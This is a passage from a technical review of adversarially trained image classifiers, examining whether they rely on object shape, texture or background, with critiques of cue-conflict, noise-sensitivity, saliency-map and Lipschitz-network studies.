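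CIFAR-10 images are too small to stylise or shuffle sensibly. On saturated CIFAR-10 images, the standard network was 31.1% accurate, the underfitted network 26.1%, and a network trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget 59.4%.

Counting only images that a network had classified correctly only partly corrects for the robust networks' lower accuracy, because each network is tested on its own set of images and a less accurate network may keep mostly the easy photographs. The underfitted network is a better control, and its results show that lower accuracy can't explain the pattern. On Caltech-256, it is nearly as inaccurate as the robust network with a budget of 8/255, but it does half as well on stylised images, less than half as well on saturated ones, and considerably better on shuffled ones.

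Adversarial training improves accuracy on stylised images, but only modestly. The robust networks still misclassified about four in five of them. Making the networks more robust didn't help, as budgets of 1/255 and 8/255 gave almost the same result on Tiny ImageNet. A network trained against a single-step attack classified 15.1% of stylised images correctly, twice the standard network's figure, although it withstood only 0.01% of PGD attacks. This suggests that robustness to PGD doesn't fully explain the improvement.

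Shuffling is also an imperfect test of shape recognition because it creates new straight edges wherever two patches meet. A network that relies on strong edges could perform worse on shuffled images even if it did not use shape.

### Shape bias on ImageNet

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran the cue-conflict test. They used an $\ell_2$ training budget of 3 and excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture belonged to the same class, which left 1,200. Adversarial training raised the shape bias from 26.4% to 65.3% for AlexNet, from 25.1% to 65.6% for GoogLeNet and from 22.2% to 70.4% for ResNet-50. These percentages count only the images that each network assigned to either the shape class or the texture class, which ranged from 669 to 877 across the networks.

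They also altered ImageNet photographs, and corrected for accuracy more strictly than Zhang and Zhu did. For each architecture, they used only photographs that both the standard and the robust network had classified correctly, so both started at 100% accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 was then less accurate than the standard one on shuffled photographs (34.5% against 58.0%), but more accurate on pictures reduced to black and white (53.9% against 17.0%), silhouettes (22.3% against 4.0%) and stylised photographs (15.6% against 10.7%).

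Chen and colleagues call the robust networks' advantage on texture-less images consistent, which is slightly too strong. The robust GoogLeNet did a little worse than the standard one on stylised photographs (12.5% against 13.7%), and the robust AlexNet beat the standard one by less than two percentage points on silhouettes. Even the best robust network misclassified three quarters of the silhouettes, although every silhouette was made from a photograph it had classified correctly.

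### Transformers and line drawings

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) extended the comparison to XCiT, a family of vision transformers. The table shows some of the reported accuracies for networks trained on ImageNet. The robust networks were trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. On cue-conflict images, an answer is correct if it matches the class of the shape. Low-pass images keep only coarse structure, and high-pass images only fine detail.

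| | Cue conflict | Silhouettes | Edge drawings | Stylised | Low-pass | High-pass | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.4 | 48.1 | 23.8 | 34.4 | 39.0 | 33.7 | 83.6 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 43.1 | 58.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 38.5 | 30.7 | 29.3 |
| XCiT-S12, standard | 25.6 | 61.9 | 37.5 | 57.8 | 46.7 | 69.8 | 98.9 |
| XCiT-S12, robust | 46.8 | 63.8 | 31.9 | 48.8 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 47.6 |
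| Humans | 77.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 47.1 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 66.1 |

On cue-conflict images, adversarial training changed the transformer in much the same way as the CNN. Its effects on the two models differed on stylised images, where the transformer got worse, and on silhouettes, where it hardly improved.

The column for edge drawings is the most relevant to outlines, because these drawings contain little else. People recognised 87% of them. The robust ResNet-50 recognised about 26%, barely more than the standard one, and the robust transformer did worse than its standard counterpart. This counts against the strong claim that adversarial training teaches networks to recognise objects by their outlines, since one would then expect a clear gain. The test isn't decisive, because thin lines on a blank background look unlike any training photograph.

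### Is the cue-conflict test measuring shape?

Cue-conflict images may contain more texture than shape. Texture fills an object's area, while the outline is only a line, so doubling the object's height and width quadruples the textured pixels but only doubles the length of the outline. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture grew steadily with the size of the object. It also grew as the textured background, initially masked in white, was faded back in. A shape bias of 25% or 70% therefore means little by itself, although one can still compare two networks on the same images.

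*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem for that comparison. Shape bias is a ratio, so it rises when a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. A network that answers 8% of the images by shape and 2% by texture gets the same score as one that answers 80% by shape and 20% by texture. The images are also hard to read. In one study, 88 participants identified the shape in 78% of cases but the texture in only 42%.

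Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. Its 6,000 images cover 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. A network gets separate scores for shape and texture. Each score is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct class among all the network's answers, so an image scores 1 if the correct class ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth.

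A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s and found no significant change in the balance between the two (p = 0.49). The network with the largest $\ell_2$ budget, 5, scored 0.43 for shape and 0.51 for texture, both lower than the standard network's scores. On cue-conflict images, however, the same network had a shape bias of 74%, compared with 22% for the standard one.

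The two results are compatible, because a network can answer by shape more often on a cue-conflict image if the competing texture affects it less, even if it recognises shapes no better than before. This would also explain why the robust networks in Gavrikov and colleagues' table gave more shape answers in absolute terms, not just as a ratio. It doesn't explain the robust CNNs' gains on silhouettes, which have no competing texture.

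The REFINED-BIAS results call for some caution. Kim, Lee and colleagues assumed beforehand that adversarial training shouldn't change the preference and counted the null result as evidence that their test works, which is somewhat circular. With a different set of more ambiguous classes, the change was significant (p = 0.006). The transformers they tested scored higher for shape than for texture, but none were adversarially trained.

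### What single channels respond to

Chen and colleagues found that networks that prefer shapes contain fewer detectors for whole objects, although one might expect more. They used Network Dissection, which compares where a channel (one of the grids of features in a layer) is active with regions that people have marked for about 1,400 concepts. The method labels the channel with the concept it overlaps best.

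In AlexNet, adversarial training more than doubled the number of colour detectors (up 117%), slightly increased texture detectors (up 7%) and cut object detectors by 28%. There were 30 fewer channels that detected dogs and 40 more that detected sky. The filters also became smoother (neighbouring weights differed less), though not in ResNet-50, where the average roughness rose slightly. In AlexNet's first layer, the smoother filters blocked most of the random noise that Chen and colleagues added to the images.

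A preference for shape can come from detectors of simple parts. A bicycle is roughly two circles joined by straight lines, so later layers can recognise one by combining a circle detector with line detectors, without any single channel standing for "bicycle". One channel in the standard AlexNet was labelled "spiralled", and therefore counted as a texture channel, but it responded to round things including car wheels and clocks. When Chen and colleagues switched it off, the network changed its answer on 18 cue-conflict images that it had classified by shape and 22 that it had classified by texture.

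They repeated this for every channel. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture channel changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet the two numbers were about equal, so they conclude that its channels are generalists. But these counts depend on how many answers of each kind the network gave to begin with. The standard AlexNet gave nearly three times as many texture answers as shape answers, so each shape answer was more likely to change. In the robust AlexNet, which gave nearly twice as many shape answers as texture answers, each texture answer was more likely to change. Switching off one channel at a time also can't show what channels do in combination.

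Network Dissection couldn't have found outline detectors, because its list of concepts doesn't include outlines. Chen and colleagues suggest adding single lines and silhouettes to the list.

### Shape as what is left over

Robust networks may rely more on shape simply because they use less texture. Texture consists largely of fine detail, which small perturbations can easily alter. A network trained to withstand these perturbations may stop using fine detail and rely on the coarse structure that remains, including shape. Gavrikov and colleagues propose a similar explanation in terms of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. Fine detail has a high frequency and broad regions have a low one.

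Zhang and Zhu's strongest evidence that robust networks recognise objects by shape rather than texture is in an appendix. On Caltech-256 photographs with the high frequencies removed, the standard network was 15.8% accurate, the underfitted one 14.5% and a robust one 71.1%. With the low frequencies removed instead, the robust network was the least accurate, at 3.6%, compared with 16.5% for the standard network and 17.6% for the underfitted one. The difference is far larger than on stylised images.

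However, if robust networks relied on coarse structure, they should do better than standard networks on any low-pass images. In Gavrikov and colleagues' table, the robust ResNet-50 did no better than the standard one, and the robust transformer did worse. Itazuri and colleagues also found that standard networks were more accurate on blurred images. Differences in filters and datasets may explain some of the disagreement.

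Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which spatial frequencies people and networks use to recognise objects. They added noise to greyscale photographs, one frequency band at a time, and recorded how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. People were sensitive to noise in a band about one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). The 76 networks had bands two to four times as wide. The band's width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51% of the variation in the networks' shape bias. But adversarial training widened the band, whereas a network that had merely stopped using high frequencies should have a narrower one.

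This result may be flawed because Subramanian and colleagues reduced the photographs to 20% of their contrast before adding noise. Robust networks do very badly at low contrast. In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests, the robust ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 29.3%, compared with 83.6% for the standard one. If a network already makes many errors, a little noise of almost any frequency may push its accuracy below 50%, which would make its band look wide.

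The contrast result suggests a better version of the deflationary reading, in which robust networks discard faint detail rather than fine detail. If brightness rises by 0.2 across an edge, cutting the contrast to a tenth reduces that step to 0.02. An attacker who can change each pixel by 4/255, or about 0.016, can then erase the edge by brightening the dark side and darkening the bright side. A network trained against this attacker gains little from relying on such a faint edge, even if it is part of an object's outline. Lowering the contrast leaves the shape intact, so a network that had learnt to recognise shapes as people do shouldn't lose most of its accuracy.

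### An experiment that would separate the two readings

Robust networks may have learnt to represent outlines, or they may only have lost other information. Researchers could test this by removing the same information from a standard network. They would measure how strong a pattern must be, at each frequency, for the robust network to respond to it, then filter everything weaker out of a set of photographs and train a second network on them without any attacks. If the second network had the same shape bias and did equally well on silhouettes, the loss of detail would be enough to explain the robust network's behaviour. If the robust network still did better, it would have learnt something beyond ignoring that detail.

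A second test would fill an object's outline with a bold, coarse texture from another class, so that adversarial training leaves the texture as usable as the outline. If robust networks prefer shape only because most textures are faint, the preference should disappear. REFINED-BIAS comes closest to this test, because it used textures that robust networks could still recognise. It found no general shift towards shape, which supports the faint-texture explanation, but only weakly, because its images never put shape and texture in conflict.

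## Do robust networks rely on the object or on its background?

A network that prefers an object's shape to its texture may still depend heavily on the background. Photographs of ships usually contain water and photographs of small birds often contain twigs, so a classifier can label many of them correctly while using little information from the ship or the bird. Experiments that alter the object and the background separately have mostly found that robust networks depend on the background more than standard networks do, especially when trained with $\ell_2$ budgets. This is the opposite of what one would expect if robust networks attended to object outlines.

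### Noise on the object, noise on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built the RIVAL10 dataset for this purpose. It has 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ships, deer and frogs, and crowd workers marked which pixels belong to the object. They then added Gaussian noise to either the object or the background. They used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and ten random draws per level for each of about 5,000 test images.

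If a network relies mainly on the object, noise on the object should reduce its accuracy more than noise on the background. The raw difference can mislead, though, because a network that noise hardly affects (or ruins completely) has little room for a difference. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the largest one possible. With $a_{bg}$ for the accuracy under background noise, $a_{fg}$ for the accuracy under object noise and $\bar a$ for their mean, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

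$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}.$$

Suppose a network is 90% accurate under background noise and 70% accurate under object noise. Two accuracies with a mean of 80% can differ by at most 40 points (100% and 60%). These differ by 20, so the RFS is 20/40 = 0.5. A network with accuracies of 82% and 78% has the same mean but an RFS of 4/40 = 0.1. A negative RFS means that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

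The researchers replaced each network's output layer with a new linear one fitted to the ten classes and left its other weights unchanged. All the networks then classified more than 90% of the unaltered test images correctly. The standard ResNet-50 reached 99.1%, and robust ones trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1 and 3 reached 97.3% and 93.8%.

The robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, far below the standard ResNets. The next lowest was SimCLR, a network that learns without class labels by giving two altered copies of an image similar features. Changing the training budget from 1 to 3 made little difference. Because the same noise adds up to a larger total change on a large region than on a small one, the researchers repeated the test with noise of equal Euclidean length in both regions. The pattern was nearly identical. They call the robust networks' low RFS surprising, since earlier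 work had linked reliance on backgrounds with greater vulnerability to attack.

Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey reduced accuracy most for the robust ResNets and SimCLR. Fitting a new output layer to the grey-background images restored high accuracy only for transformers, so the features of ResNets, including standard ones, seem to depend somewhat on the background.

The results also depended heavily on the object's class. For images of ships and birds, networks of several types were often more sensitive to noise on the background than on the object.

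### Grad-CAM maps that look equally good

For each network, Moayeri and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps, kept the region where the map had at least half its maximum brightness, and measured how well this region overlapped with the object. The average overlap was similar for all the networks. Four other measures of agreement between map and object also showed no consistent difference between the networks. The robust ResNets' maps agreed fairly well with the object.

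These maps therefore suggest that the standard and robust ResNets relied on the object about equally, whereas the noise test found a large difference. The maps could fail to show this difference for several reasons. Grad-CAM estimates which parts of the unaltered photograph support the class, while the noise test measures what happens when a region changes. Keeping only the brightest region discards weak contributions spread over the whole background. Each cell in the last layer of a deep network also receives information from a large part of the photograph, so a bright cell over a ship may partly reflect the water around it.

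A coarse map also can't separate things that lie close together. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, show a heatmap of one feature in a robust network that covers both a cougar and some wires. It became clear that the feature responded to the wires only after they altered the photograph to strengthen the feature.

The maps were still useful for finding errors. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted photographs by how poorly the map matched the object, they found photographs of ships where the map highlighted water, and of birds where it highlighted branches and feeders. A map that highlights the background is a good reason to look more closely, but a network may still rely on the background when its map highlights the object.

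### Features too large to attack

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offer a theory of why robust training might have this effect. They consider a linear model that predicts a number from several features. Only the core features determine the number. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information once the core features are known, so the best model ignores them when there is no attacker.

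Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\sigma_\theta^2$ its mean squared error on unaltered data. For normally distributed features, the researchers prove that the loss under attack is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2,$$

where $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$ and $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, this is the ordinary squared error. Otherwise it pays to accept a little more error in return for smaller weights, and which weights count as small depends on the attacker's norm.

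Take one core and one spurious feature that nearly always have the same value. Using only the core feature, with weights (1, 0), gives almost the same predictions as sharing the work, with weights (0.5, 0.5). If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, weights of (0, 0.33) also give almost the same predictions. The table shows the size of these weights under each norm. (An $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes.)

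| Attacker's budget | How the loss measures the weights | Core feature only: (1, 0) | Shared: (0.5, 0.5) | Large spurious feature only: (0, 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| $\ell_2$ | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Relying on both the core and the spurious feature helps against an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker, who has to divide a limited budget between them. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so relying on both brings no benefit and reduces accuracy somewhat, because the spurious feature isn't a perfect substitute for the core one. But if the spurious feature is larger in scale, the same small change disturbs it less, and relying on it helps even against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker.

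The researchers checked this by computing the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. As the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ budget grew, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose. For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, it rose only when the researchers scaled up the spurious features. They then changed the correlations between core and spurious features in the test data, and performance dropped more for the model that used all the features than for one that used only the core features.

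The theorem gives only the form of the loss. The result that reliance on spurious features increases with the budget comes from these calculations for particular correlations, so it may not hold for others. The model also divides the input into separate core and spurious features. A silhouette doesn't fit this division well because it depends on the pixels on both sides of the boundary.

Still, scale plausibly matters in photographs. An attacker can erase a cat's whiskers with a small change to a few pixels, but turning sea into meadow takes large changes to thousands of them. A role for scale also fits Tsipras and colleagues' toy data, where adversarial training discarded the features that were small compared with the attack budget. A feature too large to attack can survive adversarial training whether or not it belongs to the object.

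In a further experiment, the researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained standard ResNet-18s on them. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided the test images had the same tints. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on unattacked images. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about eight times the $\ell_\infty$ budget that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, so an attacker with their budget couldn't have removed the tint.

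### The same object on another background

For their main experiments, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi used publicly available ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Each architecture had a standard version and ten robust ones, five trained with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

One of the tests was ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Noise or Signal*. It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In the Mixed-Same version of the test set, each object is cut out and pasted onto a background from another photograph of the same class. In the Mixed-Rand version, the background comes from a randomly chosen class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. Since both versions contain pasted objects with rough edges, the gap mostly reflects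 how much accuracy depends on the background matching the object's class. Xiao and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6 percentage points.

Nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks had larger gaps than the standard ones, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained networks did. Random backgrounds lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.7% of its Mixed-Same accuracy. The drop was nearly twice as large, 18.9%, for the ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5.

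Waterbirds is a similar test with two classes, land birds and water birds. The bird appears on a matching background in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. The researchers fitted a new output layer to this task and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The drop in accuracy on mismatched backgrounds was larger than the standard network's for all ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and for six of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones, and it grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

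They also ran the noise test on a second dataset. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) had introduced more than a million masks covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The masks mark either parts of the object (core regions) or things that tend to appear with it (spurious regions). That study also compared 42 networks and reported that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi used the masks to compute relative core sensitivity (RCS), which works like RFS but with core regions in place of whole objects. The table compares the robust networks' results with those of the standard ResNets.

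| Test | Output layer | $\ell_2$-trained networks | $\ell_\infty$-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 (RFS) | New | Less sensitive to the object, more so with larger budgets | Less sensitive to the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M (RCS) | Original | Less sensitive to core regions, more so with larger budgets | No such reduction |
| ImageNet-9 | Original | Larger background gap in 9 of 10 | Larger background gap in 5 of 10 |
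| Waterbirds | New | Larger drop in 10 of 10 | Larger drop in 6 of 10 |

With $\ell_2$ training, all four tests give results in the same direction. They also show that the budget matters. The RIVAL10 study could easily have missed this because it compared only two budgets. The evidence for $\ell_\infty$ training is mixed. The researchers suggest that spurious features are smaller in scale when there are 1,000 classes, because a slight change to a background can make it typical of some other class. That would fit their theory, but they haven't measured the scale of spurious features in photographs.

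### Are the robust networks just less accurate?

The robust networks' lower accuracy might explain some of the difference. The ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 is 56.1% accurate on ImageNet, while the standard one is 75.8% accurate, and Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to rely less on backgrounds. Standard networks can also have large background gaps. In their tests, MobileNet-v3, a small standard network with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, had a gap of 13.6 points. This is 19.5% of its Mixed-Same accuracy, a slightly larger relative drop than the robust ResNet-50's.

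But lower accuracy alone can't explain the reliance on backgrounds. At each of the five budget steps, the $\ell_2$- and $\ell_\infty$-trained networks are about equally accurate (the ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget, for example, is 54.5% accurate), yet the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks rely less on backgrounds. Testing an underfitted standard ResNet-50, like Zhang and Zhu's control, would show the effect of low accuracy more clearly.

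Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tried to adjust for differences in accuracy between networks by dividing each network's accuracy on a harder test set by its accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other distortions to the whole photograph, this ratio was about the same for all the networks. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, the ratio was lower for the robust networks. They attribute this to the unfamiliar backgrounds. However, ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, which changes their outlines, and a network that relied on familiar outlines could do badly for that reason alone.

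### What the noise may be measuring

Another problem with RFS is that a network can score low because it relies on outlines. A network that recognised ships only by their silhouettes would have an RFS close to zero, because a silhouette is visible only if the two sides of its boundary differ, and noise on either side can hide that difference equally well. A network that relied on fine texture would suffer mainly from noise on the object and have a high RFS. The robust ResNets' low scores may therefore partly reflect a preference for shape over texture, and not greater use of the background.

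The background swaps are better evidence than the noise tests that $\ell_2$-trained networks rely more on backgrounds. In both versions of ImageNet-9, the object has a new background and there is no noise on either side of its boundary, so the versions differ only in the kind of background.

Another weakness is that the tests on RIVAL10 and Waterbirds fit new output layers. A new layer can use any of the network's features, and background features are useful when the classes are ten very different ones (RIVAL10) or when birds appear on a matching background 95% of the time (Waterbirds). These tests therefore show how easily a classifier built on the network's features comes to rely on the background, which isn't quite the same as how much the original network relied on it. This matters little for $\ell_2$ training, because the two tests with the original output layer agree. But for $\ell_\infty$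 training, the tests with the original layer show no clear effect.

The masks used to compute RCS could also bias the comparison, because Singla and Feizi's method derives them from the features of a robust ResNet-50. Noise on the regions that activate a robust network's features might harm robust networks more than standard ones. That would make robust networks look more sensitive to the object, so it can't explain why the $\ell_2$-trained ones looked less sensitive. But it could have hidden reduced sensitivity in the $\ell_\infty$-trained ones.

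### Other architectures and other groups

Most of the robust networks were ResNets, but Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found the same pattern in five other convolutional architectures, including VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, each with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. In a wider version of ResNet-50, an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 increased the background gap by half, but some $\ell_\infty$-trained versions had smaller gaps than the standard network. The researchers note that their theory doesn't explain this. They tested no robust transformers.

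The evidence that robust training increases reliance on backgrounds comes largely from one research group at the University of Maryland. Xiao and colleagues independently tried robust training to reduce the background gap and report that it didn't help. Their result counts against the idea that robust networks ignore backgrounds, but it doesn't show that they rely on backgrounds more than standard networks do.

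Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) show in *Corner Cases* that a replication of the Maryland group's finding should control for the object's size. They cite the finding, but their study is not a replication because they tested no adversarially trained networks. They removed objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted the objects back at different sizes. When the object's bounding box filled a quarter of the image, a standard ResNet-50 was 72.4% accurate on the object's own background and 55.9% on a random one. When the box filled a sixteenth, the accuracies fell to 45.8% and 11.8%, so the drop in accuracy from using a random background doubled from about 17 points to 34.

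### Bright contours and a dim background

A robust network's gradient can trace an object clearly even if the network relies a good deal on the background. In the linear example above, a weight of 0.33 on the large spurious feature was enough to produce the whole prediction. A gradient map shows the weights, so this feature would appear only a third as bright as the core feature would if it produced the same prediction by itself.

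A background can also have a large effect on the score, even if its gradient is small at each pixel, because it covers so many pixels. Suppose an object's contour takes up 500 pixels with a gradient of 0.02 each, and the background takes up 40,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.001 each. The contour is twenty times as bright in the saliency map, and most viewers would say that the network attends to it. But if every pixel changes by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, the contour adds 500 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1 to the score and the background adds 40,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 4. Nourelahi and colleagues found that a robust network's gradient usually peaks on the object, but the background could still have the larger total effect.

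This wouldn't be visible in the map, but one could detect it by using the RIVAL10 masks to add up the gradient's absolute values inside and outside the object. Moayeri and colleagues used the masks only with Grad-CAM maps, so their study doesn't show how a robust network's plain gradient divides between the object and the background. Even these sums would measure only sensitivity to small changes, and the gradient at the original photograph may not predict the effect of a change as large as swapping the background.

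Some of the clear contours may not belong to the object. Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers 1,160 pairs of an ImageNet class and a feature that a robust ResNet-50 used to predict it. The workers judged that the feature represented the background or a separate object in 160 pairs, including all five pairs examined for each of the classes seat belt, miniskirt and space bar. Researchers often use features of robust networks for this kind of work because people can easily recognise what they respond to, whether that is a beak or something in the background, such as water or a branch.

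The BlockMNIST results are also compatible with greater reliance on backgrounds, because the decoy that robust networks' gradients didn't highlight was useless for distinguishing the classes. But water in the background helps identify a ship, and a small perturbation can't remove it, so adversarial training does little to reduce a network's use of it.

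## Does the effect need adversarial training, and does it run in reverse?

Readable gradients also appear in networks trained without adversarial examples. Etmann and colleagues penalized large gradients during training and found that the gradients aligned better with the input image. Srinivas and colleagues also used such a penalty and found that the gradients looked more natural. Training on noisy images has a similar effect, as does limiting how steeply the network's output can change with its input. If readable gradients and robustness share a cause, training a network to have readable gradients might also make it robust.

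### Penalising large gradients

Drucker and Le Cun proposed the gradient penalty in 1992 to help networks generalise. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tried it as a defence, using small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (letters in various typefaces). Their gradient maps show how each pixel affects the network's certainty. The penalised networks' maps looked smoother and made more intuitive sense than those of the standard networks. Adversarial training improved the maps only slightly.

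This doesn't show that a penalty works better than adversarial training in general. Their adversarial training used a single-step gradient attack, and Mądry and colleagues found that such training gives no resistance to PGD. The maps were also compared by eye.

The penalised networks resisted attacks computed on other networks, but attacks that used their own gradients still worked. Images from these attacks also fooled the other networks and sometimes people. Eleven people each looked at 30 attacked digits and named the digit they found most plausible. For MNIST, they chose the attacker's target for 16.4% of the images made with a penalised network and 2.0% of those made with a standard one. For SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was small, and it included no images from adversarially trained networks.

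A readable gradient therefore doesn't guarantee strong robustness. But some of the successful attacks changed the digit so much that the network's new answer was reasonable, and these answers count as errors in the accuracy under attack.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the image. Unlike adversarial training, it can guarantee that the answer stays the same within a certain Euclidean distance. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, applied it to an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on images with added Gaussian noise. They chose a target class $t$ and ran PGD to maximise the average logit

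$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[S_t(x+u)\right],$$

where $u$ is noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At each step, they estimated the gradient from 20 noisy copies. The $\ell_2$ budget was 40, as in Tsipras and colleagues' large perturbations.

The standard network's images looked like grainy versions of the original, while those from the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one took on visible features of the target class. With a standard deviation of 1, PGD tended to produce a single coherent object, but at 0.25 it scattered features across the picture. Images made from random blurry starting images resembled the target class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes.

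Kaur and colleagues show these optimised images and not saliency maps, but the method has a direct consequence for maps. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[S_t(x+u)\right]=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\nabla_x S_t(x+u)\right].$$

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad, so a smoothed network's plain logit map is the SmoothGrad map of the underlying network, and some of its clarity comes from the averaging alone. But averaging can't explain all of it, because Srinivas and colleagues found that training on noisy images also improved a network's own gradients.

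### A limit on the slope

Another approach is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if $|f(x)-f(z)|\le\|x-z\|$ for any two images. If the sign of $f$ decides between two classes and $f(x)=1.5$, no change shorter than 1.5 can flip the answer. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, enforce the limit layer by layer and minimise

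$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,m-yf(x))\right],$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the distributions of the positive and negative classes. The first two terms push the classes' average scores apart, and the third penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin $m$ of it.

This loss is closely related to optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with the smallest average movement. The researchers prove that the gradient of the best possible $f$ at each image lies along the line from that image to its counterpart in the other class. If the classes are far enough apart, the gradient also points along the shortest route to the decision boundary.

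Suppose the positive class consists of the two-pixel images (0, 0) and (0, 10), and the negative class of (3, 0) and (3, 10). The optimal transport plan changes only the first pixel, by 3. The function $f(x)=1.5-x_1$ separates the classes as widely as the slope limit allows. Its gradient is (−1, 0), so the saliency map is zero at the second pixel, which varies a lot but doesn't distinguish the classes. An attacker starting from (0, 0) has to raise the first pixel by 1.5 to reach the boundary, halfway to its counterpart (3, 0).

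This gives a clear reason why a robust network's gradient might show a meaningful change, at least for the best possible function, which trained networks only approximate. In the researchers' pictures, following the gradient turns a handwritten 0 into a 5 and alters hair colour or a smile in photographs of faces. A ResNet-50 of this type trained on ImageNet had less noisy maps than a standard one. The researchers report that its maps also agreed unusually well with the image regions people marked as important, and that its plain gradient did about as well as SmoothGrad on measures of explanation quality.

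A saliency map that agrees with people is not necessarily faithful to the model. The theory also doesn't predict outlines in particular. The smallest change that turns blond hair dark covers the whole area of hair, so the gradient should fill that area, not just trace its edge.

### Choosing the norm to shape the map

Adversarial training itself can produce different kinds of map, depending on what the attacker may do. Lunk and colleagues explained why an $\ell_\infty$ budget favours sparse gradients. Gong, Dou and Farnia, in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, extend the idea to other restrictions. They give the attacker a cost $h(\delta)$ for each perturbation $\delta$. If the loss is nearly linear around the image, the attacker's best result is

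$$\max_\delta\left\{L(x)+\langle\delta,\nabla L(x)\rangle-h(\delta)\right\}=L(x)+h^*(\nabla L(x)),$$

where $h^*$ is the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. One can therefore pick the penalty one wants on the gradient and work out which attacker imposes it.

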